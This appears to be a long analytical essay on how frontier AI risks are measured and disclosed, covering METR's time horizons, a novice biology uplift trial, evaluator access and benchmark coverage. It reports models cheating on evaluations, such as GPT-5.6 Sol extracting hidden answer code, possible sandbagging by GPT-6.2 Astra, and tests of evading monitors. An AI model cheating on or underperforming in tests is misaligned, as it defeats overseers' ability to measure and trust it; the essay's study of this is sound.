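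The boundary between AL3 and AL4 matters most here, because most of the work is at AL3 and telling "close direction" from "supervision" takes judgment. Suppose exactly 90% of the work is at AL3 or AL4, and the raters wrongly rate one in ten AL3 items as AL4. If the true AL4 share is T%, the published percentage is T + 0.1 × (90 − T). A published share of 26% would then mean a true share of about 19%. The rise since February would still be large, but the published share would be too high by more than a third.

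An outsider can check the arithmetic and read the definitions of the levels, but can't check the ratings without the records. An auditor who had the records could ask people to rate a random sample of 400 items, which would take only about 67 hours at ten minutes an item. They could then estimate the AL4 share to within about 4 percentage points, not counting rater mistakes. The main obstacle is access, since the records contain trade secrets and private conversations.

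Even if the ratings are correct, the percentage is hard to interpret because AI can change the total number of projects. A comment on Redwood Research's blog calls "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does. Suppose researchers lead 100 projects a month, and AI then makes it easy to run 35 minor projects that would otherwise not have been done. If AI leads those, it leads 35 of 135 projects, or 26%, while researchers still lead 100. If AI instead took over 26 of the original 100 projects, the percentage would be the same, but researchers would lead only 74. The index is therefore better evidence of how Anthropic works than of how much faster it works.

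Alongside the index, Anthropic reported that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August, and that an online monitor checked all their actions before they took effect. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or at least 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions that month. Outsiders can't tell how many of these were dangerous and how many were false alarms. They also can't tell how many dangerous actions got through, because Anthropic reported the share of actions the monitor checked, not the share of dangerous actions it caught. Red-teaming results for the monitor would help outsiders estimate how many it misses.

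In one week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. Business Today reports that Anthropic calls these estimates conservative. Percentages let the company share information about its computing power, a highly sensitive subject, without revealing the total. But a single week may not be typical, and a company could meet a target for the safety share by classifying more of its work as safety.

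### Different readers, different amounts of detail

Under tiered disclosure, the public, auditors and governments receive different amounts of detail about the same metric. Each group should get enough to check the claims it relies on. For the automation index, the tiers might look like this.

| Reader | Possible access | What the reader could check |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The scale, the result, the number of records, and how often human raters agree with Claude | Whether the result is precise enough to support the company's claims |
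| Auditors | A random sample of records and the full rating instructions | Whether the ratings are correct |
| Government | Each company's result, with compute totals and incident reports | Whether any company needs closer attention |

Developers would also need to know what to disclose in each tier. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has published a note on this that includes specific technical questions about risk for a developer to answer, according to METR's list of its research. It can be easier for a developer to answer a question safely than to share data safely. For example, a developer could answer "Did human raters check a random sample, and how often did they disagree with the model?" briefly, without disclosing any Slack messages.

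From mid-August to late October 2026, Anthropic let METR see far more than the public does, giving it data on training, compute and unreleased models and letting it interview staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty.

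For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material, so the report includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table lets readers see roughly where the report depends on trust.

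Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the causes of the speedup are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. The second argument is fairly strong for details of research methods, but weaker for aggregate results that don't reveal them.

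There is also a good argument against the redactions. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to combine it. Second opinions are most useful when evidence is ambiguous, but the redactions prevent the public and most experts from giving them. Letting two or three independent groups see the full evidence and publish separate conclusions would partly solve this. If they disagreed, readers would learn how much the result depends on judgment.

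The arrangement did give the public information it wouldn't otherwise have had. METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but it relies on AI companies for access and free use of their models. This gives it some reason to be lenient, since a company could refuse it access next time, so it is reassuring that METR was willing to publish an unwelcome finding.

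Governments that run their own evaluations have to decide how much of their methods to publish. A government could keep its whole evaluation framework secret, including the tests, scoring rules and thresholds. Secrecy would prevent developers from training their models on the questions and attackers from learning which abilities officials considered most dangerous. But outside scientists couldn't find mistakes in the tests, a developer whose model failed would struggle to show that the test was faulty, and the public couldn't tell whether the government was being strict or lenient.

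As with developers' own reports, the case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions. A government could keep the questions private and still publish what each test is meant to measure, how it scores answers and how often it makes errors. Publishing exact thresholds is harder to justify, because a developer that knew them could aim for a score just on the safe side. An independent auditor could review the thresholds in confidence.

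### How outside access changes what is feasible

A metric's feasibility also depends on who is trying to produce it. Developers can test their own models with few technical restrictions, but outside evaluators depend on what the developer allows. The EU's Code of Practice requires that they get "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what this means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) proposes three levels of access.

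| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (black-box) | Send queries and read outputs, sometimes with the written reasoning | Minimal | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| 2 (grey-box) | Also see some internal quantities, such as the probabilities of possible outputs | Substantial | Significant jumps in capability |
| 3 (white-box) | Full access to the model's internals, and the ability to retrain it | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or launches that depend on the results |

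Evaluators with no access before release have to use the commercial product. Its safeguards can hide the model's capabilities, and query limits may prevent evaluators from collecting enough data. The developer can overcome both problems, even with only black-box access, by providing a version that doesn't refuse requests and lifting the query limits.

With grey-box access, such as the ability to read a model's output probabilities, some measurements can take far fewer queries. Suppose a model chooses between two actions and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing the harmful one. An evaluator who runs the test 300 times has a 97% chance of seeing no harmful choice. An evaluator who can read the output probabilities could learn the figure from a single query. This works best when the model gives a short answer without reasoning first. A model that reasons at length may reach different conclusions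 on different runs, so the evaluator would still have to collect many samples of its reasoning.

Time also limits which metrics an outsider can produce. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluation periods ranged from less than a week before release to more than 20 working days, and that some evaluators got no access before release. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with the 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a test needs 500 runs of ten hours each, and the evaluator can do 50 at once, the runs will take 100 hours, or just over four days. An evaluator who finds a configuration error at the end can't repeat the test in a five-day window, but with 20 working days could fix the error, rerun the test and try better elicitation.

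Deeper access carries risks for the developer. Outsiders can use output probabilities to infer some details of a model's architecture, and an evaluator who works with several companies could inadvertently pass knowledge from one to another. METR, for example, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time, which is scarce just before a launch.

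Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, on-site rooms for reading documents, and a staff member to coordinate the evaluation. Developers can also let evaluators test a model's internals through a controlled interface, without handing over the model. These proposals seem reasonable, but the evidence for them comes mostly from other fields. Some of the more ambitious technical tools, which would let outsiders compute results without seeing the underlying data, are not yet efficient enough for companies to rely on at scale.

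Access to unreleased models can change a result as well as its precision. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR estimated 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, using Anthropic's version of a capability index that combines many benchmarks. Its estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, as Infobae notes. METR could also weigh different kinds of internal evidence against each other. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff answered with little effort and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

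Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations the kind of inside access that an embedded METR team already has. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor metrics such as the automation index. With that access, they could have people re-rate a sample of 400 work records and publish how often those ratings agree with Claude's, without releasing any Slack messages.

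## When the feasible metric is not the sound one

In the last few weeks before a release, a developer can usually run a question set but not a laboratory trial. The question set precisely measures something slightly different from the risk, whereas the trial would give a rough estimate of the risk itself. Statisticians commonly combine these two kinds of error, bias and variance, into a single measure called mean squared error.

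### Bias and noise

The bias of a measurement is the distance between the truth and the average result testers would get if they repeated the measurement many times. The standard error is how much the repeated results would vary around their own average. Root mean square error combines the two:

root mean square error = √(bias² + standard error²)

Suppose, for illustration, that a cheap question set has a bias of 10 points and a standard error of 1, while a trial has a bias of 2 and a standard error of 6. The typical error is √(100 + 1) = 10.0 points for the question set and √(4 + 36) = 6.3 for the trial, so the trial is more accurate even though it is much less precise. If the true value is 30, the question set will typically give about 40, with a 95% interval of 38 to 42 that excludes the true value. The trial will typically give about 32, with an interval of 20 to 44.

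More data would reduce the trial's error much more than the question set's. Four times as many questions would halve the question set's standard error to 0.5 but leave its total error at 10.0. Four times as many participants would cut the trial's error from 6.3 to 3.6.

The ranking can reverse when the developer wants to compare two models. If the question set overstates both by the same 10 points, the bias cancels out of the difference, leaving an error of √(1² + 1²) = 1.4 points. The difference between two trials would have an error of √(6² + 6²) = 8.5 points from chance alone. So the same test can be good evidence that a model has improved but poor evidence of how dangerous it is. However, the bias may differ between the models, and so not cancel, if the newer one has started to recognise tests or cheat on them.

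Developers can estimate the standard error from their own results, but they need a second, better measurement of the same thing to estimate the bias, and that measurement is usually the one that wasn't feasible.

### A trial with 153 novices

For biological risk, the second measurement exists, at least for older models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether AI models help novices in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the web alone or the web plus frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The participants worked without guidance for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together modelled the process of making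 a virus from a known genetic sequence.

The primary endpoint was completing the three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points lower with AI to about 7 points higher. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish.

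The small effect needs an explanation because models had already beaten experts on written biology tests. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone do laboratory work teaches things that text doesn't. People with better training in using the models might have got more out of them, but participants who used the models more didn't do significantly better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check.

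Subtracting one result from the other doesn't give the question sets' bias, because one is the share of questions a model answers and the other is the share of people who finish a task. Someone has to turn the score into a prediction about people, which introduces much of the error. In a companion survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12.0% of the web-only group and 27.0% of the AI group would succeed. That predicted 15-point rise is well outside the trial's interval, so without the trial even well-informed people would have been far off.

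### Why the trial couldn't settle the question

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and the low rates they actually saw made the trial much too small. A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

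| Success rates | Web only | With AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planners' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | about 70 |
| Forecasters' prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% | about 110 |
| A doubling from a low base | 5% | 10% | about 430 |

For the last row, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025 ≈ 430 people per arm. A trial of that size on the same schedule would need 860 people and about 134,000 hours of laboratory time, compared with about 24,000 hours for the actual trial. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which from a base of 6.6% would be a rise to about 12%. The trial would therefore have missed a near-doubling of the success rate about two times in three.

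Companies had also replaced the trial's models before its result came out. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 arrived partway through, and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived four days before the end. The paper appeared on February 18, 2026, almost six months after the last session. Two days later, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to its list of tested models. Applying the trial's estimate to those models adds another bias, which probably makes AI seem less helpful than it had become.

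*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) groups 33 guidelines under five principles. One is transparency, and the other four concern validity: whether the outcome measures the intended ability, whether AI access caused the difference, whether the result applies to other people and models, and whether the statistics support the claim. The paper lists model updates during a study as a threat to causal conclusions and recommends fixing the model version. A fixed version would have made the 2025 trial easier to interpret but less realistic, since a real attacker would switch to a better model as soon as one came out. Another threat is that control-group members may use AI anyway. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the study's devices and asked about use in an exit survey, where 4 of the 76 controls admitted to occasional use. Excluding them didn't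 change the conclusions.

The guidelines also set a significance level of 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for novel causal claims. At that level, detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take about 730 people in each group. The trial's most striking positive result is significant at 0.05 but not at 0.005. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without (P = 0.025).

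A stricter significance level reduces false alarms, which makes sense for a scientific literature that has had too many of them. A developer deciding on safeguards has more reason to worry about missing a danger, and would be wrong to read "no significant difference" as "no help". The guidelines also advise reporting the size of an effect with its interval, which suits that developer better because an interval that reaches 2.62 is a reason for caution whatever the P-value.

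### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's time horizon is easier to measure and concerns a different risk, that of models doing long pieces of work on their own, such as AI research. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is expected to succeed with a given probability, usually 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than the time a model spends on them, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes.

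The estimate takes four steps:

1. METR pays skilled people to attempt software, machine-learning and security tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task.
2. It runs the model six times on each task and scores the results automatically.
3. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. It reads off the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

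The curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 4 hours and b at 0.8 (illustrative values), the model succeeds on 75% of one-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is only 42 minutes. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph demanding only 50% success doesn't address reliability at all. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but says it would need many more tasks to measure a 99% horizon accurately.

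A full evaluation takes METR one to two weeks or more, so unlike a laboratory trial, it can fit into a release schedule. Its measurements are weakest for long tasks. In January, METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest. According to The Decoder, only five tasks are 16 hours or longer. To measure the time for a long task, skilled people must spend a day or more on it, and METR's average excludes failed attempts. Three attempts at each of the other 26 long tasks would take at least 26 × 3 × 8 = 624 hours of expert time. A frontier developer could easily pay for that, but recruiting the experts and checking the tasks would take months.

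Once a model succeeds on most of the suite, the few long tasks largely determine where its curve crosses 50%. METR therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The metric also provides a real example of how bias and noise can affect results differently. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data without assuming that METR knows the human times exactly. The added uncertainty widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would have a much larger effect, shifting every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time, the time it takes for the best models' horizons to double, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the horizons by the same factor does not change their growth rate.

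The trend is less robust to the choice of tasks. When METR expanded the suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. A doubling also may not always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI models. A model's horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

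### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same basic setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats the runs in which it cheated.

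| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The estimates can be so far apart because the curve is fairly flat, so a moderate change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours, and it succeeds honestly in 6, fails in 6 and cheats in 8. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR drops those runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. On a curve with b at 0.8, those rates correspond to horizons of about 5.5, 16 and 46 hours.

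Each of the three rules has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure probably makes the model look less capable than it is, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving the runs out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval under that rule reaches 11,400 hours. The standard method's interval of 5 to 40 hours includes neither of the other estimates, because the method treats the scoring rule as fixed.

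METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend, that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models, and that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. The time horizon therefore did little to support the judgment that METR ran the tests to make.

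### After the tasks ran out

In May, METR's tracker added the last model measured with the old task suite, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder gives its time horizon as at least 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

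Automatic scoring makes the time horizon feasible to measure, but it restricts the suite to tasks that a program can score. Those may be the tasks on which AI companies can most easily train their models, which would bias the metric. The new tasks reduce this bias, but people have to judge some of the answers, which is slower and introduces disagreements between graders.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam tries to estimate the bias using real work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, models could complete tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap arises because METR's times come from people new to the task, and by one estimate a specialist could be up to ten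 times as fast. Dividing by ten still leaves the extrapolated horizons three to four times as long. Because they are extrapolated, some of the gap may come from Naam's conversion rather than METR's measurements.

### A minimum standard or a warning label

One response to a weak metric is to publish nothing below a minimum of soundness, as the must-pass rule in health care requires. The minimum should depend on the decision the metric informs. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gave a horizon of 75 to 350 minutes. The range is wide, but even its upper end is short compared with the months of work in a research programme, so METR could reasonably cite it when it judged the model low-risk. Sol's range, from 11 to over 270 hours, may include the point at which a developer would act.

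A strict minimum standard fails when no feasible metric meets it. Hong and colleagues' trial might not pass a test of statistical power, and a question set would probably fail on construct validity. A developer that excluded both would publish nothing about whether its model helps novices make pathogens, and its report would cover whichever risks are easy to measure. A developer that sets a minimum should at least list the risks for which no metric passed.

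The alternative is to publish the proxy with a label that states what it stands in for and the likely direction of the error. For Astra's virology score, the label could read "Share of written questions answered correctly. Novices may gain much less in a laboratory than this suggests." Adding a label takes almost no effort, but people tend to drop it when they repeat the number. METR's tracker explains at length what a time horizon doesn't mean and warns about values over 16 hours. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* still says that in April 2026 an AI could do 17 hours of human work, and mentions only afterwards that METR could no longer measure accurately. A range such as "11 to over 270 hours, depending on how we count cheating" is harder to repeat without its warning.

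### Using the cheap test for a smaller job

A developer could run the question set on every model and run a trial only on those that score high. If a trial costs 100 times as much as a question set, and three of a year's ten models score high, screening costs as much as 310 question sets (10 + 300), compared with 1,000 for ten trials. The saving disappears when every new model scores high. Astra already scores well above OpenAI's warning level on the virology questions, so its successors probably will too.

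The other difficulty is that a trial that starts when the score comes in will finish long after the planned launch. Screening is therefore safe only if the developer treats the model as dangerous until the trial is over, as OpenAI does when it applies its High safeguards as a precaution. But a developer that does this has a weak incentive to pay for the trial, because it can launch without one.

Developers can also use a proxy only to rule risk out, as they do when they test a model for a bottleneck ability. This works if the proxy is easier than the real task. The direction of the bias then matters more than its size. METR thinks its human times are probably longer than an expert with the usual background knowledge would need, which is a cautious error because it makes models look more capable. But ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by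 28–47%, so METR's method may also contain an error that makes models look less capable than they are.

A test can't rule out a capability if the model can do better than it did in the test. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi describes a possible case from November. GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on the High-level biology tests, although it was more capable in other areas. Among the outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found both improvements and regressions. thezvi's best guess is that the model noticed it was being tested and held back. This is speculation, and models do sometimes get worse at particular things. But a developer that can't rule out that the model held back shouldn't use the lower score to relax its safeguards.

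### Spreading the cost of the expensive study

Companies could also run one trial every year or two for a whole class of models, since they can't run one for each model. Hong and colleagues did roughly this when they gave participants models from three companies and reported one result for mid-2025 AI. Question sets could then help readers judge how much more capable a new model is than those in the last trial. A pre-release version of Astra scored well above o3 on SecureBio's virology test, so the trial's result may not hold for Astra.

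METR uses similar reasoning to extend conclusions from one model to the next. Its evaluation of GPT-5 found that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks from automated AI research, so METR could assess GPT-5.1-Codex-Max mainly by checking that it was such an increment. This reasoning fails when a model is a larger advance than it appears, or when people learn to get more out of existing models. Measuring how quickly uplift rises with test scores would also require at least two trials at different levels of capability, each large enough to give a fairly precise answer.

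Sharing the cost would make larger trials affordable. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, was one of two funders of the 2025 trial. If five companies split the cost of a trial with 860 people, each would pay for the equivalent of 172 participants, only slightly more than the 2025 trial had in total. Shared testing already works for cheaper metrics. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* describes a tracker, run by the startup Gray Swan, that measures how often different companies' models cheat in 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even if the scenarios exaggerate cheating in ordinary use, a gap that large probably reflects a real difference between the models.

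A second party can also reveal errors that a developer's own interval leaves out. *Evaluation Cards*, the June 2026 paper on how developers report test results, examined more than 100,000 published scores and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

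If every company relies on one shared study, any bias in it affects all their decisions. The study may also depend on the companies it informs. The Frontier Model Forum had a representative on the 2025 trial's advisory board, though the funders had no authority over the design. Gray Swan pays for its public assessments itself, but it has developed 12 safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. METR's evaluation of Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff. METR changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the arrangement as robust formal oversight.

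### Is a weak number better than none?

Whether reporting a weak metric helps readers depends largely on how much weight they give it. Suppose a reader's best guess has a typical error of 5 points, and the feasible test has a typical error of 10. If the two errors are independent and the reader knows their sizes, the best combination gives the test about 20% of the weight and reduces the typical error to 1 / √(1/5² + 1/10²) ≈ 4.5 points. If the reader adopts the test's result instead, the typical error doubles from 5 to 10.

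People who favour publication can point out that when METR could no longer measure the best models, others offered their own estimates. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. One Useful Thing mentions studies suggesting 17 weeks or more. At 40 hours a week, 17 weeks is 680 hours, about 20 times Todd's estimate, though the two may assume different success rates. Sol's three figures are no more precise than these estimates, but METR showed which assumption produced each.

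Publication also lets other people find the errors. METR releases its raw data and analysis code, and in March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its own calculations. ErnestScribbler used the data to test how uncertainty in the human times affects the results, and asked METR for more data to check for another possible bias.

The case against reporting a weak metric is that many readers will take the number at face value. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that AI companies have fought to outdo each other's time-horizon scores, and that it may be only a slight exaggeration to say METR's chart is holding up the global stock market. Investors who read such an influential chart are unlikely to give it only 20% of the weight. A weak number can also displace a better study, because a company that has already published a biology score may feel less pressure to pay for a trial,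 especially if the trial could make its product look worse.

Researchers who study evaluation practice ask for much more than developers provide. *Evaluation Cards* systematically reviews 52 papers from 2020 to 2025, from which two reviewers extracted 730 recommendations. Turning these into a reporting scheme required the same choice between feasible and sound. The scheme includes only items that evaluators are likely to publish anyway, because asking for more could put people off, as it had with earlier reporting tools. It leaves pilot runs, commitments made before a test and changes made partway through to separate mechanisms such as preregistration. Readers need these details, among others, to tell whether a developer chose its scoring rule after seeing the results.

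Even under this lenient scheme, published information filled a median of only 10.7% of a benchmark's documentation fields, and 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. Lowering the standard made it easier to take part, but it can't make up for information that developers don't publish.

Developers should usually publish a number from a flawed metric and state its bias, because readers can allow for a stated bias and would otherwise have no number at all. The exception is when a developer wants to use the number to justify weaker safeguards. An unknown bias could then lead directly to harm. The developer knows the test best and gains from the launch, so it should have to show that the bias is too small to change the decision.

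## Comprehensiveness: what does the whole set leave out?

A developer could publish twenty biology tests, each relevant, sound and honestly labelled, but no metric of whether its model deceives people. The criteria for single metrics wouldn't reveal this gap, because all twenty tests meet them, so comprehensiveness has to be judged for the whole set. This requires a list of what the set should cover, preferably written before anyone looks at the metrics. The Institute of Medicine's grid provided such a list for health care.

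### A coverage table for one model report

For frontier models, the EU's Code of Practice can supply the rows of such a grid. It names four systemic risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks: a model makes attacks or accidents of these kinds easier.
- Cyber offence: a model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including on critical systems.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
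- Harmful manipulation: someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The table sorts the main results of the Astra system card into columns for the four kinds of evidence: capability, propensity, safeguards and the developer's own records. OpenAI opens the card with seven headline findings, and "no headline result" means that none of the seven belongs in that cell.

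| Systemic risk | Capability | Propensity | Safeguards | Developer's records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Written biology tests, but no uplift result for Astra | Less relevant, because a person usually starts the harm | SecureBio's blocked and allowed requests; jailbreak tests | No headline result |
| Cyber offence | Meets OpenAI's Critical threshold | UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks on outside targets | Jailbreak tests | Jailbreaks found in red-teaming, without a count |
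| Loss of control | Sandbox Bench; control over its written reasoning | Working around restrictions; flags for misaligned behaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal tasks | Tests of whether the model can evade monitors | The Hugging Face incident |
| Harmful manipulation | No headline result | Emotional reliance, in tests for users under 18 | No headline result | No headline result |

The manipulation row is the thinnest. Emotional reliance is a real concern, but it is very different from a campaign to change what a population believes. The gap probably reflects OpenAI's own risk categories. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has capability chapters on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but none on manipulation. Outsiders can fill part of such a gap. For example, Gray Swan's tracker has 17 indicators, which according to UA.News include dark patterns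 (designs that steer users towards choices they wouldn't otherwise make).

Broad rows can also hide gaps. Most of the CBRN evidence in the table concerns biology, so a reader who saw only a filled row might wrongly assume that OpenAI had published as much about nuclear or radiological risks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale technological risks, found the same pattern when it compared eight companies' reports on 2025 models. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no chemical evaluations, while Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro covered all four parts of CBRN. Five companies reported testing for cyber risks, four for scheming or misalignment, and three for the ability to do AI research. The comparison had no separate row for manipulation, so it could not show gaps there.

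A table like this shows whether evidence exists but not how good it is. The CBRN capability cell, for example, contains several scores but no uplift result. Some empty cells also matter more than others. Few people would miss a CBRN propensity metric, but a developer with no safeguard metric for cyber offence would lack evidence that its whole case for release depends on.

### What 194,955 benchmark questions cover

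In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) asked how well public benchmarks cover the risks in the Code. They listed the benchmarks in public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. All five companies reported the general-knowledge test MMLU, but only two reported TruthfulQA and only two reported BBQ, a test of social bias. The researchers set aside coding and mathematics benchmarks, kept five of the others, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of difficult expert questions. The final set had 194,955 questions.

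The Code lists 13 capabilities and nine propensities that bear on systemic risk. For a sample of 597 questions, experts marked which of these each question tested, and three AI models labelled the same sample. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. (Kappa is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.) The researchers then used Gemini to label every question.

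In the average benchmark, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned hallucination (false information presented as fact) and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question in the six benchmarks tested whether a model can evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or do AI research.

Prandi and colleagues then grouped the labels under the four systemic risks. The second column below shows the resulting shares. The third column counts only the labels closest to each risk.

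| Systemic risk | Published share of questions | Questions most directly about the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| CBRN | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN capabilities |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber capabilities |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | 5 on autonomy, none on evading oversight |

The 88.2% figure for manipulation is misleading. Nearly all of it comes from questions on hallucination and social bias, and a model that gets its facts right could still be very good at changing people's minds. The researchers also counted labels, so a question with two labels counts twice. The 642 questions about manipulation itself are only 0.3% of the total, so the benchmarks hardly cover any of the four risks. Even the 0.4% for loss of control is too high. Of its 844 questions, 813 are labeled "misalignment", and Prandi and colleagues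 found that these mostly test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams.

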